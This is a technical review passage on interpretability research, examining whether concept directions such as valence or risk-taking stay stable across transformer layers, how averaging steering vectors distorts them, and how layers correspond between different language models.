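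Bigelow and colleagues studied how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's emotion ratings of a short story change as the story progresses. After each sentence, they prompted the model to rate from 0 to 10 how happy or sad the story was, along with four other emotions. They trained linear probes to predict these ratings from the activation at the end of the story so far, then steered the model with the probes' weight vectors.

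Adding the vector for happiness at one layer did not change the ratings. Probes at later layers showed that the effect disappeared within a few layers. When Bigelow and colleagues added vectors at layers 7 to 14, the effect lasted until the output.

They attribute the fading to self-repair, meaning that later layers correct the change. But a single layer was enough when they steered with a difference of means, so the fading is not a general property of single-layer interventions. Marks and Tegmark found that logistic regression weights can steer much less well than a difference of means, which suggests another explanation. The probe vector may point partly along features that help with prediction but have little influence on later layers. The later probes also read along different directions, so they could miss the added vector even if it is still in the residual stream.

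Steering at several layers adds a larger total change to the activations than steering at one, so part of the benefit could come from the size of the change. A fair comparison would set the strength of each intervention so that their side effects are similar. The experiment used one model, with its weights compressed to 4 bits, so the range of layers that worked may not carry over to other models.

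If the direction changes between layers, it makes sense to add each layer's own vector instead of the same vector at every layer. Henry describes a pilot on sentiment in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in which a single fixed direction had almost no effect in the deep zone, while separate directions for each layer had the strongest effect. The pilot tested one concept in one model, and nobody had independently confirmed that the text stayed coherent at the strongest setting.

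### Averaging the vectors

Averaging is the riskiest use of a band, because it combines vectors that may point in different directions. Suppose $n$ layers each have a concept vector of length 1, and every pair of these vectors has cosine $c$. The cosine between their average and any one of them is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)c}{n}}$$

If the unit-length concept directions at eight layers have a pairwise cosine similarity of $c = 0.99$, their average has a cosine similarity of 0.996 with each of them, so averaging does almost no harm. With $c = 0.3$, that similarity falls to 0.62, which puts the average about 52 degrees from the concept direction at every layer in the band. Reading along the average then picks up other features that lie between it and those directions.

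In 34 cases where a concept peaked in two separate zones, one early and one late, Henry found that the mean cosine between the two directions ranged from 0.12 to 0.41 across concepts. Averaging two such vectors gives one that is roughly 33 to 42 degrees from each.

The average is even less representative when the vectors differ in length. If two perpendicular vectors have lengths 1 and 10, their average has a cosine of 0.995 with the longer one and 0.10 with the shorter. Because difference vectors tend to grow with the residual stream, an unscaled average over a wide band may mostly reflect its last few layers. Scaling each vector to length 1 before averaging prevents this, but doesn't make the directions agree.

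Opposite vectors cancel completely when averaged, and a trajectory can hide the fact that two layers have opposite vectors. Henry ignores the sign of every cosine, so a direction that reversed between two layers would appear not to have moved. Checking the signed cosines before averaging would reveal the reversal.

Averaging can also create relationships between concepts that exist at no layer. Let $a_i$ and $a_j$ be the vectors for two emotions at one layer, and $b_i$ and $b_j$ their vectors at another. The inner product of the two averages is

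$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left(a_i \cdot a_j + b_i \cdot b_j + a_i \cdot b_j + b_i \cdot a_j\right)$$

The first two terms compare the two emotions within each layer. The last two compare one emotion at the first layer with the other emotion at the second, and they can make the pair look closer or further apart than it is at either layer. Concatenating each emotion's vectors from the two layers, instead of averaging them, leaves out these cross terms.

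To justify averaging a concept's vectors across layers, a researcher needs the cosines between those vectors. A stable arrangement of concepts relative to each other is not enough. Hollowell's similarity of 0.999 across layers 27 to 34 compares tables of cosines between emotions, and those tables would stay the same if all 171 vectors rotated together from one layer to the next.

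## Does a direction stay the same from layer to layer?

Most of the evidence suggests that a concept's direction changes from layer to layer. Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because a noisy estimate or an unsuitable measure can make a stable direction appear to change. If the direction were the same at every layer, the choice of layer would matter little, since a vector from layer 12 would also work at layer 20 and averaging the two would do no harm.

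### Cosines across layers

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, used nine methods to extract directions for risk-taking from four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They wanted to know whether steering changes what a model says about its appetite for risk, what it does in gambling tasks, or both. Some methods contrast instructions to play a card game boldly or cautiously, some contrast the model's own bold and cautious choices in the game, and others contrast descriptions of people. Every method gives a separate direction at each layer, so the researchers could compare each method's directions across the middle layers (8 to 22 in Llama-3.1-8B).

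The absolute cosine between versions of a direction from two layers is about 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees, when the layers are two apart. When they are eight apart, it is close to the value for two random vectors, which averages about 0.012 in a 4,096-dimensional residual stream. All four models show this pattern. The persona direction is the exception among the nine methods. Kocielnik and colleagues computed it by telling the model to adopt a bold or a cautious personality and averaging the activations over its replies. Its versions still have a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 when they are 14 to 16 layers apart.

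Two directions can rotate from layer to layer while the angle between them stays the same. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore compute the cosine between directions within each layer, then average the cosines. Averaging each direction over the layers first changed their results by a factor of about eight. They argue that this is because it mixes nearly perpendicular vectors and destroys the relationship between the directions.

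That explanation seems incomplete. Suppose two directions each have a unit vector at two layers, with a cosine of 0.5 between them at both layers, and the vectors at one layer are perpendicular to those at the other. If each direction is averaged over the two layers, the cosine between the averages is still exactly 0.5. If the cosine is instead 0.5 at one layer and −0.5 at the other, the cosine between the averages is zero, while the mean of the absolute cosines is 0.5. Sign changes like this could account for the gap, so reporting the signed cosines too would help. The advice to compare within a layer holds either way.

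The relationships between directions were only partly stable across layers. At every depth tested, directions from the model's own choices stayed nearly perpendicular to those that changed its questionnaire answers. But directions from different methods that both changed questionnaire answers became more alike with depth. The fitted line for their absolute cosine rises by about 0.37 between a quarter and three quarters of the network's depth, with most of the change in the first half of the network. Two groups using different methods could therefore find similar directions at the middle layer but different ones a few layers earlier.

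### A simple model of the rotation

A very simple model gives almost the same cosines. Suppose each layer adds a component that is perpendicular to the current concept vector and to all its earlier versions, and exactly as long as the current vector. By Pythagoras, the vector's length grows by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ per layer. The original vector $d_\ell$ is still there in full, so its inner product with the new vector stays at $\lVert d_\ell \rVert^2$, and

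$$\cos(d_\ell, d_{\ell+k}) = \frac{\lVert d_\ell \rVert^2}{\lVert d_\ell \rVert \cdot 2^{k/2}\lVert d_\ell \rVert} = 2^{-k/2}$$

This is 0.5 after two layers and 0.06 after eight.

The model can't be right in detail, because it implies that concept vectors grow sixteenfold every eight layers, or about 46,000-fold from the first to the last layer of a 32-layer network. Kocielnik and colleagues report that their vectors' raw lengths vary more than 100-fold across layers. If 100-fold growth came entirely from perpendicular additions, spread evenly over the network, the cosine would be 0.74 after two layers and 0.30 after eight. Noise may explain part of the difference, but the layers probably also remove some of the old vector.

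In a second version of the model, which includes this removal, each layer shrinks the old vector to 71% of its length and adds a perpendicular component that restores the original length. The cosines are the same as in the first version, even though the vector doesn't grow.

The two versions differ in whether the layer 12 direction still works at layer 20. In the first, the gap between the two groups of texts along that direction is as large at layer 20 as at layer 12, although other activity may have grown. In the second, the gap has shrunk to 6% of its original size. A low cosine is consistent with both, so it doesn't show whether later layers have erased the old signal or just added to it.

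Both versions also leave out additions along the existing vector, though these would slow the rotation, and in both the vector turns by 45 degrees at every layer. The turning is less even in Henry's data. The sharpest one-layer turn within a zone averages about 52 degrees, and the zone's first and last directions are about 73 degrees apart on average. Much of the turning may therefore happen in a few layers.

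### Steering with a vector from another layer

Even if the concept's direction changes between layers, a vector from one layer may still steer the model when added at another. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, each with its own vector. It starts from a feature at layer 28 of Gemma-2-9B that strongly affects the output, and finds the most similar features at other layers. Their cosine similarity to the layer 28 vector tends to fall with distance from layer 28, and so does their steering effect. But adding the layer 28 vector at earlier layers steers about as well as adding it at layer 28.

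A likely reason is that the residual stream carries the added vector forward to the later layers that respond to it. The result therefore doesn't show that the earlier layers represent the feature along the same direction. A vector may still change the output as intended when it is added a few layers earlier, but reading the feature at that earlier layer requires a direction found there.

Sinii and colleagues trained a vector at each layer. They then added one layer's vector to the residual stream, recorded the average change it caused at each later layer, and compared that change with the vector trained there. The cosine similarity between the two fell quickly to nearly zero as the distance between layers grew. However, all the vectors except the last layer's caused similar changes in the final activations, so vectors from two layers can have much the same effect without being versions of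 the same direction.

### Drift in the whole stream

Researchers had seen representations change between layers before they compared concept vectors across them. The logit lens works only if an earlier layer uses roughly the same directions as the last layer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens gave implausible predictions for several models, which they attributed partly to "representational drift".

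One way to measure the drift in Pythia 12B is to compare the covariance matrices of the activations at each layer, which record how the entries of the residual stream vary together. Two entries with very high variance appear at layer 4 and dominate the matrices from that layer on. Without those two entries, the matrices become steadily less similar as the layers get further apart.

Their tuned lens corrects for the drift by learning a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$ for each layer:

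$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" trained a matrix and offset for each layer to match the model's final predictions. The tuned lens predicted text much better than the logit lens did, so the earlier layers contain a lot of usable information in a different linear form from the final layer's. A lens trained on one layer usually worked on nearby layers with a modest loss of performance. The loss was greater where the layers' covariance matrices differed more, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between the loss and the similarity of the matrices.

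This drift is compatible with the finding of a cosine of 0.5 after two layers, although it looks gentler. The lens and the covariance matrices depend on everything in the stream, while a concept direction is a small difference between two averages, and a single layer can change that difference a lot. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) also found that whole activation vectors are fairly similar at adjacent layers, and more so in larger models. A high cosine between whole activations is therefore weak evidence that one concept's direction has stayed the same.

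### Why a high CKA or RSA score can mislead

Van der Ben and colleagues compared the arrangement of 171 emotion vectors, and separately the valence direction, across the layers of Gemma-4-E4B. The arrangement was similar throughout, with a CKA of at least 0.73 between any two of the 40 layers they read. But the valence direction was consistent only within certain ranges of layers. With stories written by Gemma, these ranges were layers 2 to 8, 9 to 14 and 28 to 40, and the cosine between the valence directions of adjacent layers was at most about 0.55 and sometimes negative. They conclude that two layers can have similar representations without sharing a valence direction.

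CKA ignores rotation, so it would be 1 if every emotion vector turned together. It can also stay fairly high when part of the arrangement changes, because it weights each component by the square of its variance. Take a layer whose emotion vectors vary along two perpendicular components, with variances of 5 and 3. Now keep the first component and replace the second with one that orders the emotions in an unrelated way. The CKA between the old and new arrangements is

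$$\frac{5^2}{5^2 + 3^2} = 0.74$$

even though three eighths of the variance now describes something else. A minimum of 0.73 therefore leaves room for substantial change in how the emotions are arranged.

One dominant component may also explain the CKA of nearly 1 between layers 2 and 11 of Apertus-8B, the other model in the study. With Gemma's stories, the correlation between the first component and human valence ratings is 0.0894 or 0.0895 at every layer from 2 to 8. The first component probably orders the emotions in almost the same way at all of these layers, and that order has little to do with valence. Something like the two high-variance entries in Pythia could produce this pattern, and we could then learn very little about emotion from the high CKA.

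RSA also ignores rotation, so its scores need a baseline. One baseline is the score of 0.882 between emotion vectors built from Gemma 2 27B's token embeddings and those built at layer 31. For the first set, Hollowell averaged the embeddings of the tokens in each story, then built the vectors as he had at layer 31.

| Measure | Token embeddings | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to layer 31 | 0.882 | 1 |
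| Cosine of "afraid" and "scared" | 0.960 | 0.987 |
| Cosine of "joyful" and "happy" | 0.916 | 0.977 |
| First component with valence ratings | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Second component with arousal ratings | 0.18 | 0.67 |

The embeddings score well because stories about similar emotions use similar words. "Afraid" and "scared" are already close together before the model combines information across tokens. The overall similarity is still 0.882 even though arousal is mostly missing from the second component, so a score can be this high even when the property a study is about has been lost.

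The first twelve layers have a high average agreement with layer 31, at 0.887, but the embeddings' agreement is almost as high. On a scale where the embeddings score 0 and layer 31 scores 1, the first twelve layers average 0.04, layers 12 to 21 average 0.14 and layers 22 to 26 average 0.81. On this scale, most of the change towards the later arrangement happens between layers 21 and 27.

### Principal components that change places

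The cosines for the valence direction in Gemma-4-E4B may exaggerate how much it rotates. Van der Ben and colleagues use the first principal component if its correlation with human valence ratings is statistically significant, and otherwise the vector that correlates best with those ratings. In the later layers, where the first component captures little of the valence, this rule may switch back and forth between different vectors. With Gemma's stories, the first component's correlation is 0.136 at layer 17, 0.188 at layer 18 and 0.142 at layer 19, and it is significant only at layer 18.

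The rule therefore selects the first principal component at layer 18, although that component accounts for less than 4% of the variance in the ratings, and it may select a quite different component at neighboring layers. Because principal components are perpendicular, the cosine between the directions selected at neighboring layers can drop to about zero when the rule switches components, even if the model's own directions haven't changed.

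In Gemma 2 27B, arousal moves between the second and third principal components and changes sign before layer 27. This may be because the two components have similar shares of the variance, which are 13.4% and 11.6% at layer 31. If the shares were equal, PCA would have no basis for choosing one pair of perpendicular axes in the same plane over another. Someone who followed the second component from layer to layer could conclude that the arousal direction turns or even reverses, even if the plane that contains it hardly moved.

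A researcher can avoid this problem by defining the direction without ranked components, for example as the average vector for agitated emotions minus the average for calm ones. Henry uses differences of means, as do most of Kocielnik and colleagues' methods, so component swapping can't explain their main results.

### The same label for a different feature

A low cosine can also mean that the labels pick out different features at different depths. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trains probes on simple factual statements without the word "not". Probes from layer 4 upwards separate true statements from false ones almost perfectly. But the probes from layers 4 to 10 have an AUROC of about zero on negated versions of the same statements, the same reversal Marks and Tegmark found in early layers. Probes from the middle layers work on both kinds of statement.

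One possible explanation is that the early probes detect whether two things belong together, such as a city and its country, regardless of whether the statement contains "not". If so, the truth directions from layers 6 and 16 represent different features, and a low cosine between them isn't evidence that one feature has rotated. Testing each layer's direction on negated statements would reveal this, but using more statements of the same kind wouldn't.

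### Noise from small samples

A difference of means contains sampling error, so two estimates of the same direction can have a low cosine similarity. Braun measures how well a steering vector represents its data by averaging the cosine similarity between the vector and the difference from each pair of texts. If these differences point in very different directions, a reliable estimate needs many pairs.

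Suppose the individual differences have length 1 and an average cosine of $c$ with one another. For two directions estimated from separate sets of $n$ pairs, the expected cosine is approximately

$$\frac{nc}{1 + (n-1)c}$$

With $c = 0.1$, this gives:

| Pairs per estimate | Expected cosine between two estimates |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.47 |
| 16 | 0.64 |
| 120 | 0.93 |
| 250 | 0.97 |

Kocielnik and colleagues compute several of their directions from very few texts. One contrasts a bold instruction with a cautious one over eight rounds of the card game, and another compares 16 game boards with 16 others. The persona direction uses 120 replies per side and changes least across layers, which would be expected if the changes came from noise in the small samples.

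But sample size probably isn't the whole explanation. The method based on personality profiles uses 15 phrases per side and 16 neutral snippets. That gives 240 activations per side if it combines every phrase with every snippet, though only 16 of the snippets are distinct. Its direction still changes quickly from layer to layer. The persona method also averages over whole replies, whereas most of the others read a single token. A long reply may contain something steadier, such as a consistent tone.

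Independent noise could also have only a limited effect. If the errors at different layers were independent and equally large, they would multiply the cosine by the same factor at every distance. The measured cosine two layers apart is about 0.5, and the true cosine can't exceed 1, so that factor must be at least about 0.5. The true cosine eight layers apart would then be at most about twice the measured value, which is still close to zero.

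However, the errors are unlikely to be independent, because the directions at both layers come from the same texts. If the 16 bold boards happen to contain larger numbers than the cautious ones, that coincidence affects the difference of means at every layer, and the residual stream carries it forward. A direction that consisted entirely of such coincidences could also be similar at nearby layers and less similar at distant ones, so the fall in the cosine doesn't rule out noise.

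Henry provides the best evidence for real rotation. He reports that with 250 pairs per concept, noise in the estimates alone would lower the cosine only to 0.970. The cosine between a zone's first and last directions averages 0.285, and it is below 0.5 in 91.5% of his combinations of concept and model. Noise can't plausibly explain a gap that large, except perhaps in the Gemma 2 models, whose estimates he considers unreliable. His result doesn't show how much of the faster rotation in Kocielnik and colleagues' data is real.

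Some directions from different layers are much more similar than these averages suggest. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports steering vectors from Gemma-3 12B for several kinds of cue in the prompt. Three of them, from different layers between 12 and 41, have cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another. They may share a large component that has nothing to do with the concept, like the high-variance entries in Pythia. If the shared component does relate to the concept, its direction stays similar over much of the model's depth. A fourth vector didn't align with these three, and a vector from layer 3 didn't align with others for the same cue, so this stability may not extend to every cue or to the earliest layers.

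### Separating rotation from noise

An experiment that gives each layer's direction its own set of texts could separate rotation from noise:

1. Collect several hundred pairs of texts for one concept and divide them at random into two halves, A and B, with no topic in both.
2. Compute a difference of means at every layer, separately for each half.
3. Take the signed cosine between half A's direction and half B's direction at the same layer. This measures the noise.
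4. Take the signed cosine between half A's direction at one layer and half B's direction at another.
5. Repeat the whole procedure with many random splits and several sample sizes.

If the direction stays the same and the estimates are equally noisy at both layers, the cosines in steps 3 and 4 should match. If the direction rotates, the cosine in step 4 will be lower, and dividing it by the cosine in step 3 gives a noise-corrected estimate of the cosine between the two layers' directions. Because no text contributes to both directions, chance features of the texts can't make the layers look more similar than they are.

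The table shows what to expect with $c = 0.1$. In the second row, the true cosine between layers eight apart is 0.06, as in the simple model.

| | Same layer, 16 pairs per half | Eight layers apart, 16 pairs | Same layer, 250 pairs per half | Eight layers apart, 250 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Rotation and noise | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.97 | 0.06 |

The researcher can use the same activations to check whether later layers erase the old direction. This means projecting half B's activations at layer 20 onto half A's direction from layer 12 and measuring the gap between the two groups. If the gap is about as large as it was at layer 12, the old signal is still there and later layers have only added to it. If the gap has nearly disappeared, later layers have removed the signal.

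An even easier test is possible for risk-taking. Kocielnik and colleagues could recompute the persona direction from random sets of eight or 16 of their 120 replies per side. If its cosine across layers fell to the level of the other methods, the persona direction probably seemed stable because of its larger sample. If the cosine stayed at 0.4 to 0.5, something else would have to explain the stability, such as averaging over whole replies. They could test that explanation by reading only the last token of each reply.

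## Does the same depth fraction mean the same thing in another model?

The same depth fraction means only roughly the same thing in another model. When researchers compare all the activations that two models produce for the same texts, early layers tend to match early layers and late layers tend to match late ones. But a single concept can be clearest at very different depths in two models. Because the arrangement of concepts changes from layer to layer, two research groups that both read a direction at 67% of depth in different models may be comparing different stages of processing.

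### Valence in Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B

The largest mismatch is in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, which repeats the Claude emotion study on two open chat models, Apertus-8B (32 layers) and Gemma-4-E4B (42 layers). Van der Ben and colleagues had each model write nine short stories for each of the 171 emotions without naming the emotion, then ran both models on both sets of 1,539 stories. A difference between the models probably comes from the models themselves if it appears with both sets, and from the stories if it appears with only one.

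For each emotion, they averaged the residual stream over all tokens in its nine stories. They then removed the main components of variation among 40 neutral stories, as Hollowell did with neutral dialogues. At every layer, they found the first principal component of the 171 emotion vectors and correlated it with human valence ratings from the NRC lexicon.

The last two columns show what a researcher would have found by reading both models two-thirds of the way up.

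| Model | Stories by | Peak layer | Depth | Correlation at peak | Two-thirds layer | Correlation there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | Apertus | 23 | 72% | 0.72 | 21 | 0.69 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma | 31 | 97% | 0.76 | 21 | 0.57 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus | 13 | 31% | 0.79 | 28 | 0.02 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma | 16 | 38% | 0.83 | 28 | 0.10 |

Gemma has the higher peak with both sets of stories, but that researcher would have concluded that valence is the main axis of emotion in Apertus and not in Gemma, where neither correlation differs significantly from zero.

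Choosing a different fraction wouldn't help, because no fraction gives a correlation above 0.4 in both models. In Gemma, the correlation never exceeds 0.21 after layer 16. In Apertus, it stays below 0.21 from layer 2 to layer 18, then rises steeply.

Two-thirds is also an awkward depth in Apertus because the correlation rises steeply there. With Gemma's stories, it is 0.20 at layer 20, 0.57 at layer 21 and 0.72 at layer 22, and all three layers are "about two-thirds" of the way through the model.

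The paper's text gives two different peak layers for Gemma with Apertus's stories, 13 in one paragraph and 16 in the next. Its layer-by-layer table supports layer 13, where the correlation is 0.79, compared with 0.75 at layer 16. The text also places the collapse in Gemma's correlation around layer 18, but nearly all of the drop occurs between layers 16 and 17, from 0.75 to 0.13 with Apertus's stories and from 0.83 to 0.14 with Gemma's.

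Apertus's correlation peaks at layer 23 with its own stories and at layer 31 with Gemma's, a difference of a quarter of the network. With Gemma's stories, however, the peak is only the highest point of a plateau, since the correlation is 0.75 at layer 23 and 0.76 at layer 31. Layer 31 is also the last layer that van der Ben and colleagues read. With Apertus's own stories, the correlation does decline, from 0.72 at layer 23 to 0.59 at layer 31. The steep rise in correlation is better than the peak for matching layers, because it comes at nearly the same depth with both sets of stories.

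Van der Ben and colleagues compare their peak correlations with the 0.81 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Claude figure comes from a single layer about two-thirds of the way up, while each of their peaks is the highest of 31 or 40 values, so the comparison favours the open models. At the same depth as Claude, Apertus scores 0.57 or 0.69 and Gemma at most 0.10. Van der Ben and colleagues also write that Claude's correlation peaks in the middle-to-late layers, as Apertus's does, but a value from one layer can't show where the peak is.

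### Whether valence really disappears in Gemma

Gemma's correlation collapses in a single layer. Layer 17 could erase valence from the residual stream that quickly only by writing an output that almost exactly cancels it. More likely, some other difference between the emotion vectors became larger than valence, so valence moved to the second component or lower. This would also explain why the overall arrangement of the emotions stays similar through the collapse. Van der Ben and colleagues infer from that similarity that the model preserves the valence information, but their correlations can't confirm this because they cover only the first component.

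Averaging over every token may have added such a difference. In some models, the first token has a much longer activation vector than the rest. Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) found in *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* that the first token had the longest vector for every text they tried in Qwen, Pythia and SmolLM. This token affects the average more in a short story than in a long one, so the first component could partly reflect story length. Apertus's stories range from 65 to 665 words, and with nine per emotion, the average length may still differ between emotions. Removing the neutral components should reduce this effect but may not eliminate it. Hollowell's replication on Gemma 2 avoids the problem by starting the average at the 50th token.

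Another Gemma 4 model shows no sign of a collapse. *Gemotions*, an informal replication on the 60-layer Gemma4-31B, used 1,000 stories per emotion and also started at the 50th token. The first component accounts for 32% to 39% of the variance at all eleven layers tested, from 8% to 92% of depth. *Gemotions* labels this component valence at every layer, based on the emotions at each end of it, but reports no correlation with human ratings. The two Gemma models may really differ, or the collapse may depend on how researchers extract the vectors.

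### Best depths in Jeong's twelve models

Jeong used the same texts and the same procedure for all twelve models, and chose each model's best layer by the lowest mean cosine.

| Model | Layers | Best depth, base version | Best depth, chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28 | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 24 | 54.2% | 45.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 40.6% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 39.3% | 39.3% |
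| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | within 5 points of the chat version | 37.5% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 26 | 34.6% | 57.7% |

Jeong gives the overall range as 25% to 58%, but the depths for individual models imply a minimum of about 34%.

The evidence for Jeong's conclusion that best depth is a "family signature" is thin. Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2 have nearly the same best depth although one model is 2.7 times the size of the other, but Llama is the only family with two sizes. Mistral's best depth is also closer to Llama 3.2's (1.3 points away) than Llama 3.1's is (1.8 points), and the base version of SmolLM2 is within a point of Qwen. All of these gaps are smaller than one layer.

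In Gemma-3 1B, the best layer moved from 34.6% depth in the base model to 57.7% in the chat version, but this large shift may be an artefact and not an effect of chat training. The base model became numerically unstable at 16-bit precision, and its scores were undefined from about layer 12 onward. The chat version's best layer is 15, so the search in the base model could not have chosen it. In Qwen, Mistral and Llama 3.2, chat training did not move the best layer.

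The difference between 38% and 54% depth doesn't show that Llama distinguishes emotions earlier than Qwen does, because Jeong's measure also depends on how similar the vectors' lengths are.

### Best depths for other kinds of information

*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) tested each layer's activations on a multilingual text-embedding benchmark. The best depth was about 70% in Qwen3 models and near 50% in Llama 3 and Gemma 3. The paper's fixed strategy is to read at the average, 60%, which is about ten percentage points from the best depth in each family.

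The best depth varies even more for probes that detect hallucinations (false statements by the model). In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), it ranges from 9% in GPT-2 Small to 85% in Qwen2.5-7B, leaving out a model whose best layer was the embedding, which the paper suspects may be an error. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) suggests counting back from the last layer instead. These are the median best layers for three sizes of Qwen3 at one of the two token positions it tested:

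| Model | Layers | Best layer | Depth fraction | Layers from the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 28 | 19 | 0.68 | 9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 25 | 0.69 | 11 |
| Qwen3 32B | 64 | 53 | 0.83 | 11 |

Matching by depth fraction works for the two smaller models, but in the 32B model the same fraction gives layer 43 or 44, about ten layers too early. Counting layers from the end works better here, but it isn't a general rule. At the other token position, the distances from the end were 9, 11 and 7 layers. At the first position, the median distance also varied between datasets, from 9 to 15 layers.

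Some differences in peak depth have little practical effect. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested probes at a range of depths and found that, for each model and concept, the AUROC varied by at most 0.04 across depths from three-eighths upward. Two models' best depths could therefore be 40 percentage points apart even if a probe worked almost equally well at both. To establish that a mismatch matters, a study needs to show that the signal is much weaker at the other model's best depth. The valence correlations in Apertus and Gemma-4-E4B show this, but Jeong's best depths alone can't.

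### Matching layers by their nearest neighbours

The other kind of evidence comes from comparing whole activations. In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) compared 24 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They ran 2,048 web texts through each model and recorded the last token's activation after every layer. At each layer, they found the ten other texts whose activations were most similar to each text's. They measured the similarity of two layers as the share of these neighbours that the layers have in common, averaged over the texts.

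Wolfram and Schein scored the similarity of every layer of one model to every layer of another. If the models go through similar stages in the same order, the highest scores form a diagonal from the first layers to the last. They found a statistically significant diagonal for every pair of models.

Corresponding layers need not be at equal fractions of depth, though, and they describe the shared progression as "stretched and squeezed" to fit each model. In their opening example, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B (31% of depth) and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B (48%) share seven of one text's ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.05 expected by chance. Matching by fraction would have paired Llama's layer 10 with Gemma's layer 13. Near the top, layers 30 and 40 share six neighbours and are at almost equal fractions (94% and 95%). This is only one text, and layer 20 may not be the best match for layer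 10, so the example shows that a stretch is possible but doesn't measure its size.

A match between layers may also have little to do with the concept under study. Many of the neighbouring texts in the earlier pair of layers end with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. Two layers could represent such features similarly and still differ in how they represent emotion.

### Learning which layers correspond

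Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, train a system called MATCHA to predict one model's activations from another's. The way it combines the layers shows which ones correspond:

1. Run the source and target models on the same prompt and record the residual stream at the last token after every layer.
2. For each target layer $\ell$, give every source layer $j$ a weight $\alpha_{\ell j}$. The weights are positive and sum to 1, and they can change with the prompt.
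3. Combine the source layers using these weights: $\tilde{h}_\ell = \sum_j \alpha_{\ell j} h_j$.
4. Convert the result to the target model's space with a linear map and a small network, which are the same for all layers.
5. Train all of these parts together to minimise the squared difference from the target's real activations.

One study trained a separate map for each of the 42 ordered pairs of seven chat models, which have 16 to 36 layers. Much of the weight fell near the line where the depth fractions of the two models are equal. When the models had different numbers of layers, the pattern curved away from that line around the middle of the network. The correspondence was less clear for pairs that included Gemma-2-2B.

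To see how much the choice of layers matters, Sudakov and colleagues also trained versions with fixed pairings. They then took the predicted activation for a new prompt and checked whether the nearest real activation in the target model came from the same prompt. These are the shares of successes:

| Layer matching | Same number of layers | Deeper to shallower | Shallower to deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
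| Equal depth fractions | 0.727 | 0.757 | 0.686 |
| Counting back from the end | 0.716 | 0.759 | – |
| MATCHA | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.808 |

Matching layers by equal depth fraction did best overall among the simpler methods, and MATCHA improved on it by 0.09 to 0.12. The improvement was 0.106 even for models with the same number of layers, so much of it probably comes from combining several layers and adapting to each prompt rather than from correcting the depth.

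The data also show little difference between matching layers by equal depth fractions and matching them by counting back from the end. When two models have the same number of layers, both rules pair the layers identically, so the gap of 0.011 in the first column must come from something else, such as the training runs. The gap for deeper to shallower models is only 0.002. Equal fractions did better on a reversed version of the test, which starts from the real activation and looks for the nearest prediction (0.918 against 0.874).

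MATCHA typically spreads the weight for each target layer over a band of source layers. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so moving weight between them may change the prediction very little. The spread therefore doesn't necessarily mean that one target layer performs the computations of several source layers. Sudakov and colleagues found that keeping only the highest-weighted source layer made the results much worse, but they had trained the rest of the system on combinations of layers, which puts single layers at a disadvantage in this test.

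### Optimal transport

Shah and Khosla (2025), in *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, match all the layers of two models at once. Optimal transport is a method for moving a quantity from one set of places to another at the lowest total cost. They first use it to match the individual entries of two layers' activation vectors by how similarly they respond to the same texts. The cost of the best match, $C_{\ell m}$, measures how different layer $\ell$ of one model is from layer $m$ of the other. They then choose weights $P_{\ell m}$ that minimise $\sum_{\ell,m} P_{\ell m} C_{\ell m}$, subject to

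$$\sum_m P_{\ell m} = \frac{1}{L}, \qquad \sum_\ell P_{\ell m} = \frac{1}{M}$$

where $L$ and $M$ are the numbers of layers. Every layer in a model therefore gets an equal share of the total weight.

They applied this to Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Early layers matched early layers and late layers matched late ones, although the method does not require the matches to be in order.

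This is evidence that the order is similar, but it can't show that equal fractions correspond. Each layer in a model gets an equal share of the total weight, so if the matches are in order, they must fall on the line of equal fractions. For example, if one model has two layers and the other has four, each layer has half of the weight in the smaller model and a quarter in the larger one. The only plan that keeps the order matches the smaller model's layer 1 with the larger model's layers 1 and 2, and its layer 2 with layers 3 and 4. If the smaller model's layer 1 really corresponded to the larger model's first three layers, the method couldn't show it. For the same reason, the bow in MATCHA's maps could not appear here.

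A clear diagonal also doesn't mean the layers match strongly, because the method picks the best plan even if others are almost as good. Shah and Khosla reconstructed one model's activations from the other's and correlated the result with the real ones. Randomly reassigning the layers reduced the correlation from 0.558 to 0.510 for the two Llama models, and by only 0.009 to 0.022 for the other five pairs. They expected the random version to do fairly well, since it still matches the entries within each pair of layers as closely as possible.

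Matching individual entries is also a questionable way to compare residual streams, because their entries don't correspond between models. Shah and Khosla developed a version of the matching that allows rotations, and it gave clearer correspondences between vision models, but they found that it took too much computation to run on language models.

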